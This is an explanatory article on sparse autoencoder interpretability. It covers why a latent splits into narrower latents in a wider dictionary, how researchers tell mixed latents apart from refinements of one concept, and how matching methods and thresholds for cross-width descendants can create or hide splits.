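# When a sparse autoencoder latent splits in a larger dictionary: mixed meanings or finer subcases of one concept

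## What does it mean for a latent to split, and for a latent to be composite?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as the sum of a few parts from a large dictionary. Each part is called a latent. Researchers use SAEs to study how trained networks work because many latents respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They choose the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary trained on the same activity often has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent. This is called feature splitting. Splitting alone doesn't show whether the broad latent lumped together things with little in common or stood for one concept whose subcases the larger dictionary lists separately.

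### Activations, concepts and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, the activation vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Work on SAEs mostly starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, and $c_j$ is the strength with which the concept is present (zero when it is absent), then the activation vector $x$ is roughly

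$$x \approx c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + c_3 w_3 + \dots$$

with most of the strengths at zero on any one token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate this with the token "Canada", where the activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

A space of $m$ dimensions can have only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably uses far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this problem in small networks trained on synthetic data, for example with five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When the features were present often, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When features are rare, such networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions,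 which is called superposition.

Overlap between concepts does little harm when they rarely occur together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers the smallest case, in which two concepts share a single dimension, $x = c_1 - c_2$, and each strength is either 0 or 1. A positive value means the first concept is present, and a negative value means the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and give 0, the same value as when neither is present. If each concept appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear together in one input in ten thousand.

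Superposition makes it hard to understand a network neuron by neuron. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, and many concept directions will have some component along it. Neurons are therefore often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to a single coherent concept is monosemantic. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concept directions are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the concepts don't overlap. An SAE is an attempt to find the concept directions themselves.

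### The sparse autoencoder

The version that most later work builds on comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a report by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. It has an encoder, which determines how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder, which turns the firing latents back into an activation vector. For latent $i$ the encoder computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

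where $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. In effect the encoder scores how well $x$ matches the pattern in row $i$ of $W_e$, and the latent fires only if the score clears a threshold. The decoder then adds up the contributions:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, a vector of length one in the same space as $x$. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

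$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the total amount of firing. A good solution rebuilds each activation closely with little firing, which in practice means few latents at a time. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the directions longer and the firing weaker. Later designs often drop the penalty and impose sparsity directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input.

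An SAE's width, or dictionary size, is the number of latents it has. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The two can vary independently. For example, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the language model GPT-2 small with widths from 768 to 98,304, and L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

The loss rewards close reconstruction and sparse firing. It has no term for concepts, so researchers can only hope that training produces latents that match what a person would call a concept. Early papers can obscure this by using "feature" both for the unit of the dictionary and for the concept it should capture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish the two by calling the unit a latent.

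The encoder and decoder also have separate weights, so what makes a latent fire can differ from what it adds to the reconstruction. In a replication that appeared alongside the report by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

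### The first splits

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They found that similar latents formed clusters, and that these clusters grew with dictionary width. Their most detailed example is base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and two other symbols.

The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, labelled A/0/45, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, which together seemed to fire on the same tokens. The 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. A/0/45 is called the parent, and the three latents that replaced it are called its descendants.

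One of the three latents fired mostly on letters within base64 and another mostly on digits. This distinction is useful for predicting the next token, even in a random string. The two latents made largely the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent promoted digits much less. Bricken and colleagues traced this to how the text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally have become one token, so a single-digit token suggests that the next token is not a digit.

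The third descendant took longer to explain because it followed no obvious rule. The clue was that it responded particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The team decoded the strings on which each latent fired most. The third latent's strings contained stretches that decoded to ordinary ASCII text, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit latents did. So at least the dictionary, and perhaps the model, separated base64 that encodes readable text from base64 that does not. The explanation for digits is better supported than the ASCII one because it draws on the latents' effect on the model's output, which was not used to train the SAE. The ASCII explanation rests on reading the strongest examples.

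The other well-known case is a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, A/0/341, also from the smallest dictionary. It raised the probability of generic continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". Its narrower relatives in the 16,384-latent dictionary raised the probability of more specialised words: "dataset" and "classifier" for a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, "quotient" and "subgroup" for one for abstract algebra and topology, and "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" for one for gravitation and field theory. Here too, the descendants differ in what they predict as well as in where they fire. Some latents both split and merged between one dictionary width and the next, so a descendant could have more than one parent.

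Bricken and colleagues conjectured from these cases that there is an ideal set of "true features", which training would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. They proposed that many of these features lie in tight clusters, with small angles between them, because they have similar effects on what the model does next. A dictionary with too few latents to represent every feature in a cluster would learn less specific latents that together cover about the same features. A small dictionary would then be a summary of a large one, and a latent would split when a larger dictionary had room to represent the features more specifically. The conjecture would also explain some odd latents in small dictionaries, such as one that fires on every word-initial "P". The model would have many features for "P" in different contexts, which the small dictionary had collapsed into one latent.

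The same report also raises doubts about this conjecture. If the model represents some things as continuous families, with no separate members to count, splitting could go on indefinitely and there may be no correct number of features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, argues that dictionary learning splits hierarchies whether or not the network encodes them as hierarchies. If so, a split would be evidence about the dictionary learning method at least as much as about the network.

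It is also unsettled whether splitting is desirable. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. This is a refinement, a split whose descendants are subcases of one concept, and each descendant is easy to interpret. But the larger dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, a concept the network may well use. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) separates splits that introduce a new conceptual distinction, which it considers desirable, from splits that do not. These judgments require a way to tell whether a latent stands for one concept or several.

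### Three ways of being composite

A latent is composite if it stands for more than one concept. That description covers three different conditions, and much of the disagreement about splitting comes from failing to distinguish them.

The most familiar kind of composite latent is the mixed latent, which fires for any of two or more unrelated concepts. Its prototype is the polysemantic neuron that fires on citations and Korean text. A latent that fired on either Korean text or HTTP requests, and on nothing else, would be a mixed latent.

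A combination latent, by contrast, fires only when several concepts are present together. Leask and colleagues give the example of a latent for "blue square", which does not fire on blue circles or red squares. If the network represents colour and shape separately, such a latent is a defect because it fuses two concepts. But if the network has some dedicated use for blue squares, the latent may represent a concept in its own right.

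A latent for "the" in physics can look like a refinement, because it covers a subcase of "the", or like a combination latent, because it represents the conjunction of a word and a topic. Bricken and colleagues wondered why they found so many separate latents for "the" (over a hundred in one of the larger dictionaries) when a model could represent the word and the topic independently and add the two. They guessed that the model does treat the pairs as units to some extent, since adding "words that follow *the*" to "words common in physics" gives a less precise prediction than a dedicated representation would. They allowed that the sparsity penalty might be the cause instead.

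Both conditions so far concern when a latent fires, whereas a mixed direction concerns what the latent adds when it fires. A latent has a mixed direction when its decoder direction contains part of a second concept, even though it may appear to fire for only one. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this with synthetic data containing two concepts, whose directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ were at right angles. The second concept could occur only with the first, and did so a fifth of the time. They then trained an SAE with a single latent. Ideally its direction would have been $w_1$, but it also contained a component of $w_2$, about a quarter as large as the component of $w_1$. As a result, whenever the first concept occurred alone, the reconstruction also included a little of the second. They call this blending of correlated concepts in an SAE that is too narrow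 "hedging".

The extra part of a latent can also be negative. In similar synthetic experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a latent may include a negative component of a concept that tends not to occur with its own. Their hypothetical example is a latent for French poetry with a negative Harry Potter component, which few people would guess from the texts on which the latent fires.

These conditions can overlap, and no single measurement distinguishes them. A mixed latent that helps reconstruct both its concepts must have a decoder direction with a component of each, and so must a combination latent for the same two concepts. The decoder alone therefore can't show whether the latent stands for "Korean or HTTP" or for "Korean and HTTP", so one has to check when it fires. But the firing pattern may not reveal that a latent's direction is mixed.

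### Clean examples, mixed direction

Researchers usually work out what a latent means by collecting the inputs on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they share. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only these top examples, because the other meanings appear at lower levels of activation. They therefore sampled across the whole range. When their latent for Arabic script had an activation above 5, 98 per cent of the tokens on which it fired were Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25 per cent were. The top examples alone would not have shown this drop. The drop does not make it a mixed latent, since their measure also counted punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic.

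Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others on the language model BERT, in which annotators looked for a common theme in top-activating sentences. They found one in 80 per cent of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 per cent for sentences picked at random. The experiment did not test SAE latents, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they suggest that a convincing theme is weak evidence that a direction is a natural unit of the model.

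A mixed direction poses a more basic difficulty, because the encoder determines the top examples and the fault is in the decoder. In the synthetic experiment with $w_1$ and $w_2$, the second concept never occurred without the first, so adding some of $w_2$ to the encoder as well did not make the latent fire on any additional inputs. Even a complete record of where it fired would have matched the first concept.

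Better reconstruction need not expose the problem either. Shi and colleagues set out a two-latent dictionary for the same kind of data in which the second latent fires exactly when the second concept is present, while its decoder vector is $w_2 + \delta w_1$, with $\delta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. Whenever both concepts occur, the first latent fires at strength $1-\delta$ instead of 1, and the sum comes out right:

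$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

The second latent responds to one concept, the reconstruction is perfect, and the direction is still mixed. (The decoder vectors in this construction do not have length one, a simplification that leaves the point untouched.)

Chanin and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2b. They trained an SAE of width 8,192 on one of its layers, added one latent, and continued training. For comparison, they trained an unextended copy of the SAE on the same text. The new latent appeared to respond to CSS scripts (style instructions for web pages) in HTML. They then compared the old latents with their counterparts in the copy. The one that had lost the most of the new latent's direction had top examples that all pointed to the HTML attribute "rel", which pages use mainly to link such scripts. On its examples, this latent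 was only about "rel", but its direction had also carried part of the CSS concept, and it lost some of that part after the new latent was added. This is a single case, and the labels come from reading examples, with all the weaknesses just described. The two concepts are also closely related, unlike those of a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean.

A split is identified by comparing two dictionaries, and any of these conditions could explain one. The base64 parent may have represented a single concept that the larger dictionary divided into subcases. It may instead have mixed separate meanings that only looked related, or its direction may have contained something that its examples did not show. In the case of "the", the descendants could be composite, and the simpler unit could be in the smaller dictionary. Does a split show which of these explanations is true, and which dictionary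 contains the composite latent?

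## How are a latent's descendants found in a wider dictionary?

To study how a latent splits, researchers first have to decide which latents in the wider dictionary are its descendants. They train the two SAEs separately, so latent 45 in one has no connection with latent 45 in the other. After training, they label a latent a descendant if it is similar to the parent by some measure. The usual measures compare the two latents' directions, how strongly they fire, or just which tokens they fire on. Different measures can produce different families for the same parent.

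### Similar directions

The cheapest measure is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions. Since these have length one, it is a simple product:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(i,k) = d_i \cdot d_k$$

Here $i$ is a latent of the narrow dictionary and $k$ a latent of the wide one. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so their directions lie in the same space and can be compared without alignment. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, prefer the decoder to the encoder for this comparison because the encoder must also limit interference between overlapping latents, which pulls its weights away from the concept.

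Researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between each latent in the wide dictionary and every latent in the narrow one, and treat the closest narrow latent as the parent. Bussmann and Leask point out in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that the direction of matching matters. Matching 1,536 wide latents to 768 narrow ones gives 1,536 best matches, several of which can share a parent. The reverse gives only 768 matches, one for each parent, so it can't show a split.

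Decoder similarity does not measure when a latent fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that it places no limit on how similarly two latents fire, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. The descendants of one parent could easily come close to the first case. For example, if the letter and digit latents for base64 had the same direction, their decoder similarity would be 1 even though they never fire on the same token.

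### Similar activations

The alternative is to run both SAEs on the same text and compare how strongly the latents fire. With $f_i$ and $f_k$ for the two activations and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tokens, the cosine version is

$$s_{\text{act}}(i,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

The correlation differs only in subtracting each latent's mean first, which changes little for latents that rarely fire. *SharedSAE* (2026), which correlates latents across language models, keeps the tokens on which only one of the two latents fires, because dropping them would hide real differences between the latents.

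This measure gives descendants lower scores when a split is finer, even if the split is perfectly clean. Suvorikova and colleagues consider a clean split in which the descendants divide the parent's inputs between them and each fires exactly as strongly as the parent did. The similarity between the parent and a descendant is then the square root of the descendant's share of the parent's energy (its average squared activation). Each descendant therefore scores 0.5 if the parent splits into four equal parts, and 0.1 if it splits into a hundred.

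Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem with a masked version of the cosine. They computed it over only the tokens where one latent fired, then over only the tokens where the other fired, and took the larger value. In a clean split, every descendant then scores 1. They linked latents that scored above roughly 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to read.

Activation measures also depend on the text used. Suvorikova and colleagues took SAEs trained on a very small language model and compared them on children's stories about animals and on stories about families. The SAEs stayed fixed, but how closely their latents corresponded changed with the topic in 91 of 120 tests. A sample with little base64 in it would provide little evidence about the descendants of a base64 latent.

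Activations also do not show how a latent affects the model's output. To measure this, one can remove each latent's contribution and compare the resulting changes in the output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, if the output depends linearly on the activation vector, the similarity of these changes equals $s_{\text{act}}$ multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. This similarity cannot exceed $s_{\text{act}}$, so a narrow descendant again gets a low score against a broad parent.

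### Overlap of firing, with a worked example

It is also possible to ignore strength and count tokens. Let $P$ be the set of tokens on which the parent fires and $D_k$ the set on which latent $k$ of the wide dictionary fires. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a split in these terms: the parent's set is roughly the union of the descendants' sets, which hardly overlap. Two fractions measure how close a real case comes to this:

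$$\text{share inside} = \frac{|D_k \cap P|}{|D_k|} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|P \cap (D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots)|}{|P|}$$

One measure is the share of a single descendant's firing that occurs when the parent also fires. Another is the share of the parent's firing that the descendants together account for. The rest of the parent's firing is called the remainder.

Take a hypothetical punctuation latent that fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample of 100,000. The wide dictionary has three candidates for descendants.

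| Candidate | Tokens it fires on | Tokens shared with the parent | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Periods | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Legal citations | 200 | 80 | 40% |

By chance, about 1 per cent of any latent's firing would fall inside the parent's. All three exceed that, so they are related to the parent in some way. The comma and period latents are clearly subcases. The citation latent fires mostly elsewhere and probably overlaps with the parent because citations contain a lot of punctuation. If the comma and period latents never fire together, they cover 870 of the parent's 1,000 tokens, or 87 per cent. If 60 of the citation latent's 80 shared tokens are commas and periods already counted, adding it raises coverage to only 89 per cent.

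With the comma and period latents as the descendants, the remainder is 130 tokens, which are worth reading. If they are question marks and colons, the matching has probably missed a descendant, or the wide dictionary has no latent for them. If they are Korean words, the parent also fired for something unrelated to punctuation, which the list of descendants alone would not have shown.

The activation measures can differ considerably for the same latents. Suppose every latent has an activation of 1 whenever it fires. The plain cosine with the parent is then 0.69 for commas, 0.60 for periods and 0.18 for citations, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave the parent with no descendants. The masked cosine is 0.99, 0.97 and 0.63, respectively, so a threshold of 0.4 would count all three latents as descendants.

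Counting tokens has its own weaknesses. It gives the parent's weak activations the same weight as its strong ones, although weak activations are often the least coherent. A parent that fires on most tokens will also fire on nearly all the tokens that activate many unrelated latents. *Tree SAE* (2026), which looks for parent and child latents within a single dictionary, reports a candidate child that had an activation coverage score of 0.98 but represented a completely different concept from its supposed parent. The method therefore adds a condition on reconstruction.

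### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues did the most thorough study of matching latents across widths. They match latents by decoder similarity, then test the matches by moving latents from one SAE into another, which they call SAE stitching. They applied it to their eight GPT-2 SAEs and to two of the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Stitching is possible because a reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. One can add a term from another SAE without retraining anything:

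$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{narrow}} + f_k(x)\, d_k$$

When many latents move, the offset is a weighted average of the two SAEs' offsets, which are nearly identical anyway. If latent $k$ carries information that the narrow SAE lacks, adding it should reduce the reconstruction error. If the narrow SAE already represents that information, the sum includes it twice and the error should rise.

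Leask and colleagues added each of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary in this way, one at a time. Latents with a low maximum cosine similarity to the existing latents mostly reduced the error, and those with a high one mostly increased it. They therefore set a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2, and call latents below it novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. For the Gemma SAEs, the switch from reducing to increasing the error came at a lower similarity, so they used 0.4.

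Bussmann and Leask give the counts behind the GPT-2 threshold in their account of the same experiment:

| Effect of adding the latent | Novel latents (657) | Reconstruction latents (879) |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

The threshold is a good guide for novel latents, 96 per cent of which lowered the error. It is much less reliable for reconstruction latents, since almost a third of them also lowered the error. A latent can therefore be close to a parent in direction and still add something that the narrow dictionary lacked.

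A reconstruction latent must replace the narrow latents it would otherwise duplicate. To decide which to remove, Leask and colleagues built a bipartite graph, a network in which links run only between the narrow dictionary's latents and the wide dictionary's. Two latents are linked if their decoder similarity exceeds the threshold. For each connected group, such as a parent and its two descendants, they remove all the narrow latents and add all the wide ones together.

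With these two operations, they could gradually widen the dictionary from 768 latents through 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 to 12,288. They first added the novel latents, which lowered the error but raised L0 because more latents could fire. They then swapped the connected groups, which on average lowered L0 and slightly reduced the error further. The transition was similarly smooth for the Gemma pair.

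The fall in L0 fits the idea that many descendants represent what the parent already did, while letting the SAE use fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues report that the swapping phase as a whole improved reconstruction, although individual swaps generally increased the error while almost always reducing L0. Both results could hold if a minority of swaps help a great deal, or if groups work better once their neighbours have been swapped too. An SAE's latents are trained to reconstruct inputs together, so putting one family of descendants into the old dictionary isn't a fair test of how well it reconstructs in its own. Still, the results suggest that greater sparsity is a large part of the descendants' benefit.

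Leask and colleagues justify using decoder similarity partly by its agreement with activation similarity. For pairs of latents from the 768- and 1,536-latent SAEs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between the two measures was 0.87, where 1 would mean that either measure determines the other exactly. This supports the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7, but not the Gemma threshold of 0.4, which is below that range and applies to a different model. The result also comes from only a doubling of width. With a larger increase, more parents should split into many parts, and the square-root effect should then make the two measures agree less.

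### New arrivals are not descendants

The 657 novel latents make up 43 per cent of the 1,536-latent dictionary. Some mismatch would occur even without a change in width, since 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7 between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". According to Bussmann and Leask, its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent dictionary are latents for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.352); "surely", "no doubt" and "probably" (0.301); and "protect", "security" and "privacy" (0.299). Each is somewhat related in meaning, but none is a plausible parent.

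The 768-latent SAE, which lacked the "make sure" latent, had a higher reconstruction error on inputs where that latent fired in the larger SAE. Its mean squared error was 3.292 on those inputs and 2.703 on the rest, a difference of 0.589, compared with a difference of 0.293 for the larger SAE. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent.

A new latent like this gives no evidence about whether an older latent was composite, because the smaller dictionary either left "make sure" out or represented it poorly with latents for other things. By contrast, both SAEs have a latent for the word "with". These two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and similar effects on the output, so the latent carried over without splitting. Counting the extra latents a wider dictionary has for a topic can't measure splitting, because the count doesn't separate descendants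 from new latents.

### Families with several parents

A descendant can have more than one parent, which makes matching harder to interpret. Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents had high decoder similarity to several latents in the smaller dictionary, so their connected groups could contain two or more parents as well as two or more descendants. They interpret these latents as compositions of the smaller dictionary's latents, and tested this with another SAE trained on the decoder directions. The descendants of latent A may therefore overlap with those of latent B.

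A method that pairs latents one to one can't represent any split. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), compared one-to-one pairing with matching each latent to its nearest one, repeats allowed, for SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. When allowing repeats gave a latent a closer match, that match already had a partner under one-to-one pairing. One-to-one pairing gives such a latent a worse match, and in a comparison of widths it would do the same to every descendant after the first.

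Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no link between latents with a share. They express each latent's energy as a fraction of its dictionary's total, and an algorithm plans how to move that energy to the latents of the other dictionary. The plan must move all the energy and give every receiving latent its full amount. Among the plans that do this, the algorithm favours those that move energy between latents that fire alike, with a small penalty that keeps the plan from being too concentrated. In their idealised clean split, the plan gives each descendant exactly its share of the parent's energy, however many descendants there are.

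The shares can differ between the two directions. Two SAEs for the children's-story model each had a latent whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". One latent sent 98.75 per cent of its energy to the other, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of what the other received. Applying a threshold would record a match but hide that nearly half of the second latent corresponds to something else. The experiment compared training runs at the same width, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure any splits. The method also has to assign all the energy, so in a comparison of widths even a novel latent would be given partners, and only the high transport cost would show that they were poor matches.

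### How a threshold can create or hide a split

Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but note that it is close to the point where the effect on error changes sign for most latents, and to the cosine of 45 degrees (about 0.707). The choice matters more than this suggests for judging what a split shows about its parent.

Consider a parent whose direction is the average of the directions of its $n$ descendants, and suppose every two descendants have the same cosine $c$ with each other. The cosine between the parent and each descendant is then

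$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

Bussmann and Leask report in the discussion below their post that a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE splits into latents for single days in the 49,152-latent SAE, and that the weekday latent's direction is close to the mean of the single-day directions. If the seven single-day latents had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the parent and pass the threshold.

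For unrelated concepts, $c$ should be near zero. If a parent mixed two such concepts equally, each would have a cosine of 0.707 with it and barely pass the 0.7 threshold. Three concepts mixed equally would each have a cosine of 0.577 and fail. So even if the wide dictionary separated a mixed latent perfectly into its three meanings, the procedure would record a parent with no descendants and three novel latents. More generally, at most two mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine above 0.7 with the same parent, because the squares of such cosines can't add up to more than 1. With a threshold of 0.4, the limit is six.

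Unequal mixtures are harder to spot. Suppose a parent's direction is $0.8\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors and the decoder directions of two latents in the wider dictionary. The parent's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the first latent and 0.6 with the second. If the matching threshold lies between these values, only the first counts as a descendant, so the split looks like one latent that changed slightly and an unrelated new one. Matching by decoder similarity at a high threshold therefore favours refinements over mixtures, and a survey of splits found this way would tend to underestimate how many parents were mixed.

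A threshold can also produce a split where there was none. Suppose a parent reappears in the wide dictionary almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.99, and a new latent has a cosine of 0.72 with it. With a threshold of 0.70, the graph shows two descendants, although the parent has not split. The threshold also affects a wide latent that lies halfway between two parents at right angles, which has a cosine of 0.707 with each. It joins both parents in one family at a threshold of 0.70, but at 0.71 it has no parents and counts as novel.

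Intermediate cases are common enough to matter. Bussmann and Leask built a dictionary by collecting novel latents from SAEs of many widths. When they didn't retrain the decoder, adding more latents eventually worsened its performance, because latents with cosine similarities of up to 0.7 still overlap enough to duplicate one another. A "novel" latent with a similarity of 0.65 to a parent can be partly new and partly a descendant.

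### Matching without a threshold

O'Neill and colleagues assign every latent of the larger SAE to its nearest neighbour in the smaller one, without applying the cut-off. They worked with about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, each represented by an embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole text. Their three main SAEs had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents.

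Some of the families look right. In astrophysics, all three SAEs had a latent for periodicity, and the larger ones added more specific latents, such as one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a kind of active galaxy). But when every latent must have a parent, latents for new concepts are assigned one too. The latent for luminous blue variables, a type of unstable star, occurred at every width. In the largest SAE, the matching also gave it two descendants unrelated to such stars, one for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe and one for Lyman break galaxies. O'Neill and colleagues regard both as new latents and suggest that the link may come from the acronyms LBV, LTB and LBG. Forced matching can therefore make a clean parent look as if it had mixed stars, cosmology and galaxies, which is the opposite of the error caused by a high threshold.

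They also checked whether the families were consistent by matching the largest SAE to the smallest both directly and through the middle one. If splitting formed a tree, both routes would give each parent the same descendants. Some parents had identical sets, but nearly all of these sets had three members or fewer. For the other parents, the overlap between the two sets generally ranged from 0 to 0.6. Width may not be the only cause of the mismatch, since these SAEs also differed in how many latents could fire at once (16, 32 and 64). More than 1,100 latents recurred almost unchanged across three widths when this limit was fixed at 16, but the count fell sharply as the limit rose.

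## Why would a small dictionary put several meanings into one latent?

A parent latent will mix meanings only if doing so lowers the training loss, which it often does. Reconstruction error covers the whole activation vector, including the parts that come from concepts with no latent of their own. An SAE with too few latents can lower this error by mixing part of a missing concept into an existing latent. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and they traced its causes in SAEs small enough to analyze by hand.

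### One latent for two concepts

The synthetic experiment described earlier, in which one latent had to represent two concepts with perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, was one of four. In all four, each concept was either absent or present at strength 1, the first concept was present in a quarter of the inputs, and the SAE had the usual decoder offset. The experiments differed in how often the second concept occurred with and without the first.

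| Relation between the concepts | Frequency of the second when the first is present | Frequency of the second when the first is absent | Direction the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | $w_1$ only |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | $w_1$ plus some $w_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | $w_1$ plus some $w_2$, if the sparsity penalty is low |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | $w_1$ minus some $w_2$ |

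In the independent case, the offset learned the second concept's direction, $w_2$, at strength 0.2, equal to the concept's frequency. The offset behaves like a latent that is always on, so it adds a little of $w_2$ to every reconstruction. This causes a small error on the 80 per cent of inputs without the second concept, but reduces a large error on the other 20 per cent. The average error in that direction falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

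A regression argument explains the signs in the other cases. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when the first concept is present. When it doesn't fire, only the offset can approximate the second concept, and the best constant is that concept's frequency on those inputs. When the latent fires, the best constant is the second concept's frequency on inputs with the first concept. The latent has to supply the difference between the two frequencies, which is 0 for independent concepts, 0.2 for the hierarchical pair, 0.1 for the positively correlated pair and −0.1 for the anti-correlated pair. The argument is less reliable about the amounts, because a trained latent also responds a little to the second concept by itself. Chanin and colleagues found only slightly less of $w_2$ in the positively correlated case than in the hierarchical one, although the argument predicts half as much.

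Of these cases, a stronger sparsity penalty helps only with positive correlation. There, a latent that includes some of $w_2$ also fires when the second concept occurs alone, which increases the penalty. When Chanin and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1, the latent learned $w_1$ cleanly. The penalty can't remove a negative component or the hierarchical blend because neither causes extra firing. In the hierarchical case, this is because the second concept never occurs alone.

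With two latents, the SAE learned both concepts correctly in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even at the lower penalty. The blending therefore required both correlation and an SAE with too few latents. In the hierarchical case, adding a second latent causes a different problem, absorption, in which the general latent stops firing on the subcase that the new latent represents.

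### How much a blend saves

The hierarchical case is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the first concept occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs, both occur together in 10 per cent, and neither occurs in the rest. The latent uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder (a "tied" latent), with no offset and no sparsity penalty. Its direction is a unit vector at an angle $\theta$ from $w_1$ towards $w_2$:

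$$d = \cos\theta\, w_1 + \sin\theta\, w_2$$

The reconstruction is the projection of the input onto $d$. When the first concept occurs alone, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. When both occur, it is $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$, which simplifies to $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average error is therefore

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that follows the first concept exactly has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at about 0.070, when $\theta$ is about 17 degrees, which is the solution of $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1 / 0.3$. At that angle, the direction's $w_2$ component is about 0.30 times its $w_1$ component. The error rises from 0 to 0.084 on inputs with only the first concept but falls from 1 to 0.445 on inputs with both. The decrease outweighs the increase even though inputs with both concepts are rarer.

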